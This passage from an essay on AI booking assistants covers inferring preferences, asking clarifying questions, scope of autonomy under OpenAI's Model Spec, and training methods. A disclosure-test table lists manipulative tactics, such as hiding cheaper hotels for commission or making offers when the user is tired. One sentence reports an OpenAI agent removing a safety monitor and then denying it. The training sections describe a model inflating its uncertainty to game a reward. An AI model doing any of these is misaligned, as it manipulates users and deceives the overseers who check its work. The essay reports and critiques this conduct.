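Preferences can also drift without anyone intending it. Akbulut and colleagues cite earlier research on recommender systems that shaped people's preferences instead of adapting to them. A booking assistant could do the same by treating its own bookings as evidence of what the user prefers. If the user chose King's Cross on three of five trips and a mistake would cost only 2 to correct, asking is worth 0.4 × 2 = 0.8. That is too little to justify a question, so the assistant books King's Cross and says so. After ten more trips booked this way, King's Cross accounts for 13 of 15, and the assistant's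 confidence has risen from 60% to 87%. The computed value of asking about a non-refundable room has fallen from 20 to 6.7, although the user chose none of the last ten hotels.

The user's silence is some evidence of satisfaction, but only if they read the messages. The assistant should record who made each choice, give its own bookings much less weight than the user's own choices, and occasionally show the user alternatives.

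### Would the influence survive disclosure?

One way to tell help from manipulation is to complete the sentence "I suggested this because…" truthfully, including who gains and what the assistant left out. If the user would still accept being influenced in that way, the suggestion is help. Suppose the assistant recommends the hotel by the venue, which costs £40 a night more than King's Cross:

| The true reason | Does it survive disclosure? |
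|---|---|
| "The first session starts at eight, and you told me you hate early trains." | Yes |
| "You accept the first offer when you're tired, so I waited until midnight." | No |
| "The hotel pays us commission, so I left out two cheaper ones nearby." | No |
| "You asked me to talk you out of cheap rooms you later regret." | Yes, because the user requested it |

OpenAI's Model Spec bars models from pursuing extra sales for OpenAI as a goal of their own and from producing political content designed to manipulate particular people. Both practices would usually fail this test. If a father of two asks a model to challenge his choice of candidate, the model should offer relevant information and the general case for the other side, without tailoring the persuasion to him.

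The test is whether the user would accept the method, which is different from whether they keep the result. After the book experiment, Salvi and colleagues revealed which books had sponsors and again let people exchange their book for a dollar. In the groups where the chatbot had argued for sponsored books, the share who kept theirs fell by only about 5 percentage points, from roughly a third. But the alternative was a dollar, not the book they would have chosen with an impartial assistant. In the headset study, Wei and colleagues found that the advantage the readings gave the chatbot in persuasiveness ratings fell from 1.42 points to 0.33 once people knew about them. They found no clear evidence of a similar drop in how far opinions moved. Disclosure always came halfway through the session, so tiredness or practice may explain part of the change in ratings.

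A disclosure therefore has to be specific and come before the choice. The "Sponsored" label barely helped in the bookshop. A message such as "We earn commission on this hotel, and these two nearby are cheaper" lets the user compare options. A user may also dislike a suggestion that isn't manipulative. For example, suggesting a late checkout may reveal that the assistant has read about a hospital appointment.

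Developers can run a related check without guessing how users would react. Li gave each product the sponsorship in turn and kept everything else the same. A developer could repeat the request for the two London hotels after moving the commission from one to the other. If the assistant recommends whichever hotel pays the commission, it is serving the hotel. To test for the effect of timing, the developer can send identical requests at noon and at midnight and see whether the price goes up.

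## How do developers specify and train the balance?

Developers have to decide how an assistant should treat gaps in a request well before the assistant is finished. OpenAI publishes its decisions in the Model Spec, which it describes as partly a target that it trains models towards and evaluates them against. Writing "ask when appropriate" is easier than teaching a model to recognise when asking is appropriate, partly because a common way of training assistants favours confident guesses.

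### Reading past the words

In the October 2025 version of the Spec, OpenAI tells the assistant to consider the intent and context behind an instruction as well as its wording. Someone who pastes in an error message without any instruction probably wants an explanation, and someone who pastes in code with failing tests probably wants a fix. If the intent is unclear, the assistant should give "a robust answer or a safe guess" where it can, state its assumptions, and ask questions as appropriate. A robust answer works under several readings. For example, if a user with two London bookings asks when check-in opens, the assistant can give both times.

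To keep the assistant from asking trivial questions, OpenAI has it assume that users want roughly what an average, reasonable person would want. It needn't ask, for example, whether the user would like a room with heating. The assumption doesn't help when reasonable people differ, as they do about arriving the night before. It can also be wrong for people with unusual needs. An assistant that relied on it alone might put a wheelchair user on the second floor of a hotel without a lift, because most travellers can manage stairs. OpenAI treats the assumption as a weak default that gives way to explicit or implicit instructions, so a past request for an accessible room should override it.

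Inferring a goal doesn't give the assistant permission to pursue it by any means. In OpenAI's example, a user is having difficulties with a peer. The assistant can suggest ways to approach the peer but must never message the peer on its own initiative, even if that might resolve the problem.

The rules are stricter for agents. If the user's goals are unclear, an agent should minimise the expected irreversible harm from a misunderstanding. It should lean towards confirming before a consequential step if an instruction seems at odds with what the user is trying to do, if the user may have made a slip such as leaving out "not", or if it is unclear who wrote the instruction.

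### One confirmation for a whole trip

OpenAI accepts that an agent can't confirm every step of a long task, so it requires a scope of autonomy, meaning agreed limits on what the agent may do, spend or access without checking with the user. A product's design can set this scope. For example, if a user has switched on automatic changes in a coding app and asks the agent to fix a memory leak, they have already agreed to edits in that code. If the product doesn't set the scope, the agent has to negotiate it with the user.

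The Spec's example is a business trip to London. The user asks for flights from San Francisco and a hotel near Canary Wharf for March 15–18, and tells the assistant to go ahead and book everything through a saved travel account. The assistant still pauses once to list what it plans to do and ask whether that sounds right.

| Item in the assistant's summary | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Arrive in London on March 15, return on March 18 | The user's dates, read one particular way |
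| Non-stop flights | Assumed, and labelled as an assumption |
| Three nights near Canary Wharf | The user's request |
| Airport transfers and local transport | The user's request |
| At most $4,000 in total | Proposed by the assistant |
| All bookings finished within 24 hours | Proposed by the assistant |

The wording of the dates lets the user catch a misreading before spending any money. Flights from San Francisco usually reach London the next day, so arriving on March 15 means leaving on March 14, and the user may have meant to leave on the 15th. The user set no budget, so the assistant had to suggest one. The summary still leaves out some details, including whether the fares and the room are refundable.

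OpenAI suggests recording the scope in a structured form, with fields for the permitted tools, the maximum cost and the latest time, plus free text for everything else. Software can then block a payment that would take the total over the maximum, to $4,100. The assistant still has to interpret free-text notes such as "the user prefers to be near the venue", because software can't easily check them.

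The agent may not exceed the agreed limits even when doing so would serve the user. If spending $150 over the budget would buy a direct flight instead of one with two changes, the agent should tell the user and ask for approval. Every scope needs a time limit, after which the agent stops until the user confirms a new scope. Any agent given part of the work must keep to the same limits.

A scope can be too narrow as well as too broad. OpenAI warns that repeatedly asking users to confirm trivial actions could train them to approve everything. Anthropic reports that users reject only 3% of permission prompts, which suggests the worry is justified. A good scope settles the most consequential uncertainties at the start, so that the user makes a few real decisions instead of approving dozens of actions with little thought.

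### Making a wrong guess easy to undo

Within its scope, the agent should prefer reversible actions. In another of the Spec's examples, a user asks the assistant to unsubscribe them from newsletters they don't read and delete "old promotional emails from the last 6 months". In the approved reply, the assistant proposes to list the newsletters that have gone unopened for months before it unsubscribes from any, and to archive the promotional emails instead of deleting them. In the reply that OpenAI marks as a violation, the assistant starts unsubscribing and deleting at once.

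The mailbox shows which newsletters the user hasn't opened, but not which of them they would miss, so the assistant lists them and lets the user choose. The phrase "old promotional emails from the last 6 months" could mean everything that arrived in that period or only the older part of it, but the assistant doesn't ask which. Archiving makes most of the uncertainty harmless, because the user can get the emails back if the assistant archives too many.

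But archiving isn't quite what the user asked for, and it doesn't help someone who wants to free up storage. The assistant in the example addresses this by offering the safer method and asking if the user would like anything handled differently. If it had archived the emails and said they were deleted, it would have replaced the user's instruction with its own.

OpenAI also prefers actions the assistant can reverse over ones the user must reverse. A hotel room that the assistant can cancel after a one-word reply from the user is better than one the user can cancel only by phoning the hotel, even if both are fully refundable. The assistant should consider a backup or a trial run before an irreversible step, and record what it did.

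Some lookups have side effects too. In one example, a user gives their income and social security number and asks whether they qualify for a tax credit. A web page offers instant verification if the assistant opens a web address containing both details. Opening it looks read-only but would send both to whoever runs the site, so the assistant should find the answer elsewhere.

If uncertainty remains, the Spec calls for reasonable assumptions that would be acceptable across the plausible scenarios, which doesn't always mean acting on the most likely one. Suppose a user will probably travel on the morning of a conference but may arrive the evening before. A refundable booking that includes the earlier night suits both plans, provided the assistant points out the extra night and the user can cancel it. Booking only for the more likely plan could leave the user without a room that night.

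### What changed in 2026

OpenAI has revised these rules several times. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, Mowshowitz lists one rule from an earlier version, dated February 2025, as "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate". It was a guideline, the weakest kind of rule, which context can override without the user saying anything. OpenAI added the rules for agents later, according to its *Model Release Notes*.

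| Revision | Change that affects inferring and asking |
|---|---|
| September 2025 | Added the rules on scope of autonomy and side effects |
| August 2026 | Clarified how to handle false or unsupported premises |
| October 2026 | Added guidance on using context and memories, and revised the rule on side effects |

The August notes list no change to the rules on clarifying questions. The clarification about premises still matters for those rules, because if a user says a folder is empty when it isn't, the assistant has a reason to check before deleting it.

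The 29 October revision made larger changes. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists the values as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. A new subsection, "Consider context carefully", covers earlier conversations, memories and other evidence of what the user wants. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes its central restriction, that the model "should not use or mention context merely because it is available". The model should weigh the benefit of using context against the risk that the information is out of date, has been misread, or would reach the wrong audience.

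Several of the new rules address problems that researchers had found in memory systems. The model shouldn't treat a single request as a lasting preference unless the user says so. It should keep what the user said separate from what it inferred. A preference inferred from context may never override an explicit instruction of equal or higher authority. If the user says "book the one by the venue", the model should do that even if the user has stayed at King's Cross nine times before. If the user asks how the model used their information, it should answer fully and accurately.

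The revision also tells the model to disclose its assumption or ask when something is unclear or sensitive, or when the action is expensive. In an example from KIberblick, an agent pays bills automatically but checks with the user when the payee's bank details have changed. The standing permission covers routine bills, and the new account makes this one unusual.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found them similar in philosophy and practice. His main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they teach little about difficult cases. The bank example seems to have this problem, since almost anyone would check. A more instructive example would keep the account the same but make the bill 15% higher than last month. Some users would want the agent to ask about the increase, but those who expected it would find the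 question annoying.

Mowshowitz also reports that OpenAI moved the rule on side effects from root level, which nobody can override, to user level, which users can explicitly override. Claude Opus judged that this changed little in practice, given what users could already do, though Mowshowitz still regretted the change. The new level makes sense for someone who has a backup and says "delete it all, don't check with me". It is less comfortable when someone else would bear the loss, because the user is then waiving that person's protection.

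### How far to interpret what someone wants

In the October text, OpenAI gives more attention to the difference between what people ask for and what they would want after some thought. Under the new guidance, the model should consider how the user might respond if they saw facts they had overlooked or had a chance to reflect. If it expects them to regret sending an angry email, it can say so. But OpenAI warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", because it would be substituting its own judgement for the user's.

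In the London case, an assistant might notice that the cheapest return flight leaves at 6 a.m., a few hours after the conference dinner. It can point this out before booking, and if the user still wants the flight, it should book it. If it silently chose the noon flight instead, it might be right that the user would have changed their mind, but the user would not have had the chance to reconsider.

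Anthropic's published guidance for Claude differs from OpenAI's Model Spec more in form than in how it treats ordinary gaps in instructions. Mowshowitz contrasts the Model Spec's rules of action with the emphasis on character and virtue in Claude's constitution, and thinks the October revision widened the contrast. A rule such as a spending limit is easy to state and to enforce in software. A general disposition may work better in unforeseen cases but is harder for outsiders to verify.

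OpenAI and Anthropic take similar practical approaches. The summary of the London trip serves much the same purpose as the plan that Claude Code shows a user for approval, since both gather the assumptions in one place before any consequential step. Both companies also expect some gaps to appear later. OpenAI's agent must return to the user if it can't finish within the agreed scope, and in Anthropic's example of the travel receipts, Claude may pause when it discovers a nightly cap.

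Neither company's guidance, as described here, gives numbers for words such as "costly" or "trivial". A developer could let users set those numbers, as Horvitz did with LookOut. Otherwise, training sets them, even if nobody intended it to.

### Do models follow the rules?

OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. According to Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026), the company is testing new training methods to teach those values. A week before the October revision, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

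Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, measured compliance with an earlier version of the Model Spec. They used 596 short conversations to test 225 clauses, and wrote a note for each on what compliance would mean. Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, scored every reply five times on a scale from 1 to 7, and a reply passed if its median score was at least 6.

| Model | Replies that complied (%) |
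|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72 |
| o3 | 80 |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82 |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89 |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87 |

The rise from GPT-4o is substantial, although the older models had trained on earlier versions of the rules. The two-point drop from GPT-5 Thinking to GPT-5.4 Thinking could easily be chance. The model with the highest score also did the grading, which may have affected the results even though the researchers checked the grading notes against human labels.

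These figures are weak evidence of whether models ask when they should. The conversations are text-only and exclude agents, where a wrong guess does the most damage. They average fewer than three per clause, too few to show whether a model asks too often or too rarely. Most also present simple, everyday situations. Guo and Wolfe themselves caution against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because the prompts aren't weighted by importance or by how often they occur in real use.

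### Why rating single replies discourages questions

A model that has the rules may still break them if its training rewards something else. Assistants commonly learn from human preferences. Raters see a request with two replies and choose the better one. A separate reward model then learns to give each reply a score r, so that the difference between scores predicts the raters' choices:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

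The developer then trains the assistant to produce replies with high scores.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to book "my usual hotel", and raters compare a finished booking at King's Cross with the question "Which hotel do you mean?" Four in five raters think the user means King's Cross, so they prefer the booking because it looks right and complete. The others prefer the question. A reward model fitted to those choices scores the booking higher by ln(0.8 / 0.2), or about 1.39. The assistant therefore gets the higher score by booking King's Cross every time, including for the one user in five who meant another hotel.

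More raters wouldn't fix this, because the booking wins the vote whenever more than half of them share the assistant's guess. In effect, the training sets the confidence threshold for acting at 0.5. Under the value-of-information rule, it should be 0.93 for the refundable room and 0.98 for the non-refundable one. The raters lose nothing if the booking is wrong, so they may well vote the same way for both rooms.

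This picture is simplified, since developers can tell raters to watch for ambiguity, and a careful rater may notice that the request has two readings. But the rater can read a finished answer, while they still have to imagine what would have happened after a clarifying question. *Knowing but Not Showing* offered a similar explanation for why models that could recognise ambiguous questions almost never asked about them.

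Commercial pressure can push in the same direction. OpenAI's release notes promoted GPT-5.4 as delivering what users asked for "with less back and forth". Fewer exchanges are an improvement if the model understands the request better or finds the missing facts itself, but a model could also reduce them by guessing more. In the same release, GPT-5.4 Thinking could show a plan at the start, so that users could redirect it while it worked without having to answer a question.

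### Scoring what happens next

One remedy is to judge a reply by the conversation it leads to. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, applied this to factual questions with several valid readings. They simulated users who each had a different reading in mind, continued the conversation for another turn, and preferred the replies that led to the answers those users wanted. A clarifying question could then be preferred because the comparison included what the model did after the user clarified.

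The hotel example shows how this changes the labels. On the earlier scale, the right hotel is worth 15, the wrong one 0, and a question subtracts 1. When King's Cross is 80% likely, booking at once averages 12 and asking first scores 14, so asking is better. When it is 95% likely, booking at once averages 14.25, so booking is better. The same procedure can therefore teach the model both when to ask and when to act without asking, as long as the score includes the burden of the question. Otherwise, asking would score higher whenever any doubt remained.

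Zhang, Knox and Choi found that models trained this way improved by 5% on a measure of how well they recovered the different users' answers, compared with models trained on ordinary preference labels. They also improved by 3% in judging when a question was necessary. These gains are modest, and short factual questions are an easy setting because answers can be checked against a reference and a wrong guess doesn't lose anyone money.

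*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to longer conversations in which a user and a model write a document, solve a coding problem or work through mathematics. During training, the model proposes a reply, and a simulated user with a hidden goal continues the conversation from there. Averaging over several such continuations gives the reply its reward:

reward of a reply = average of (task success − length penalty + interaction score)

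The length penalty discourages long conversations. The interaction score is another language model's rating of how well the assistant engages the user.

On average, the trained models did 18.5% better than the comparison models at the tasks, and language-model judges rated them 46.3% higher for interactivity. The interactivity rating is weak evidence, since the training rewarded something very similar. A study with 201 people is more useful. They spent 10.4% less time and were 17.6% more satisfied when they worked with CollabLLM. The time saved suggests that the extra exchanges saved more time than they took. The satisfaction result calls for more caution, because Zheng and colleagues found that answering questions could make people happier with wrong recommendations.

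The participants were writing documents, in which a bad paragraph is easy to replace. To train an agent that spends money, such as one that makes bookings, developers would need a task score that counts losses like a forfeited deposit, and a simulation of the booking site as well as the user. Generating several possible continuations of the conversation for each reply also makes training slower and more expensive.

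### Rewarding the question itself

A score at the end of a long conversation may not show which question helped. Deng and colleagues instead train the model with a version of information gain, which gives a larger reward for a question whose answer would greatly reduce the model's uncertainty about the user's goal. If King's Cross is 80% likely and the venue hotel 20%, the uncertainty is about 0.72 bits. A clear answer removes all of it, so asking the same question again would bring no reward.

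That limits one kind of abuse, because the total expected gain can't exceed the model's initial uncertainty, however many questions it asks. But many details of a user's goal hardly matter, and a model trained on this reward alone might ask whether the user wants a high or low floor, then guess which non-refundable hotel to book. Adding a reward for completing the task should help, as long as a wrong hotel lowers that reward far more than a wrong floor does.

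Letting the model being trained supply the probabilities is also risky, because it could get more reward by overstating its uncertainty before the question, which would make the question seem more informative than it was. Using a separate, fixed model to estimate the uncertainty would remove that incentive, though its estimates could still be wrong.

An agent also has to distinguish uncertainty about the user's goal from other kinds. It may know exactly which hotel the user wants but be unsure which of two buttons confirms the booking, and the user can't help with that. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* separates uncertainty about the request from uncertainty about the action, so that only the former prompts a question. An agent that relied on a single confidence score for both might interrupt the user whenever a website was confusing. Separating the two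 doesn't make the estimates accurate, though, so they still need recalibrating.

Anthropic trains Claude directly on ambiguous situations so that it will check with the user when it should. In the real sessions Anthropic studied, Claude asked more often on harder tasks, but those figures can't show that the training caused this.

### Teaching a model to ask too much

A model rewarded for asking questions can learn to ask every time if all its training requests lack information it needs. Adding complete requests helps, but the proportions matter. Suppose half the training requests are incomplete, and the model learns to ask about 80% of those and 20% of the complete ones. Four in five of its questions during training are necessary. If only one request in ten is incomplete in real use, the same model asks 26 questions per 100 requests, and 18 of them are unnecessary.

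Developers could correct for this by training on a realistic mixture or by penalizing each needless question more heavily. They could also train on matched pairs like those in AGENTABSTAIN and reward the model only when it gets both versions right.

A model trained with simulated users may learn to depend on replies that real users don't give. Simulated users reply at once, don't get tired, and usually know what they want. They are also more forthcoming than the people in Tang and colleagues' planning sessions.

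In the hotel example, with King's Cross at 80%, asking scores 14 if the user always answers, compared with 12 for booking at once. If one user in five never replies and the assistant keeps waiting, asking averages 0.8 × 15 − 1 = 11, which is worse than booking at once. If the assistant instead books a refundable room on its best guess after a reasonable wait, the average rises to 13.4 and asking is better again. A model has no chance to learn that fallback from a simulated user who always answers. Training could include users who never reply, answer half the question or say "whatever you think", and reward the model based on what it does next.

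The simulated user may also know too much. In Ambig-SWE, it could tell the agent which files to change. A model trained with such a user would learn to ask for information it could have looked up, and would then ask the same questions of people who have never seen the code. To prevent this, the developer can limit the simulated user to facts a real user would plausibly know, and have it answer any other question as many people would, by saying it has no idea and asking the assistant to find out.
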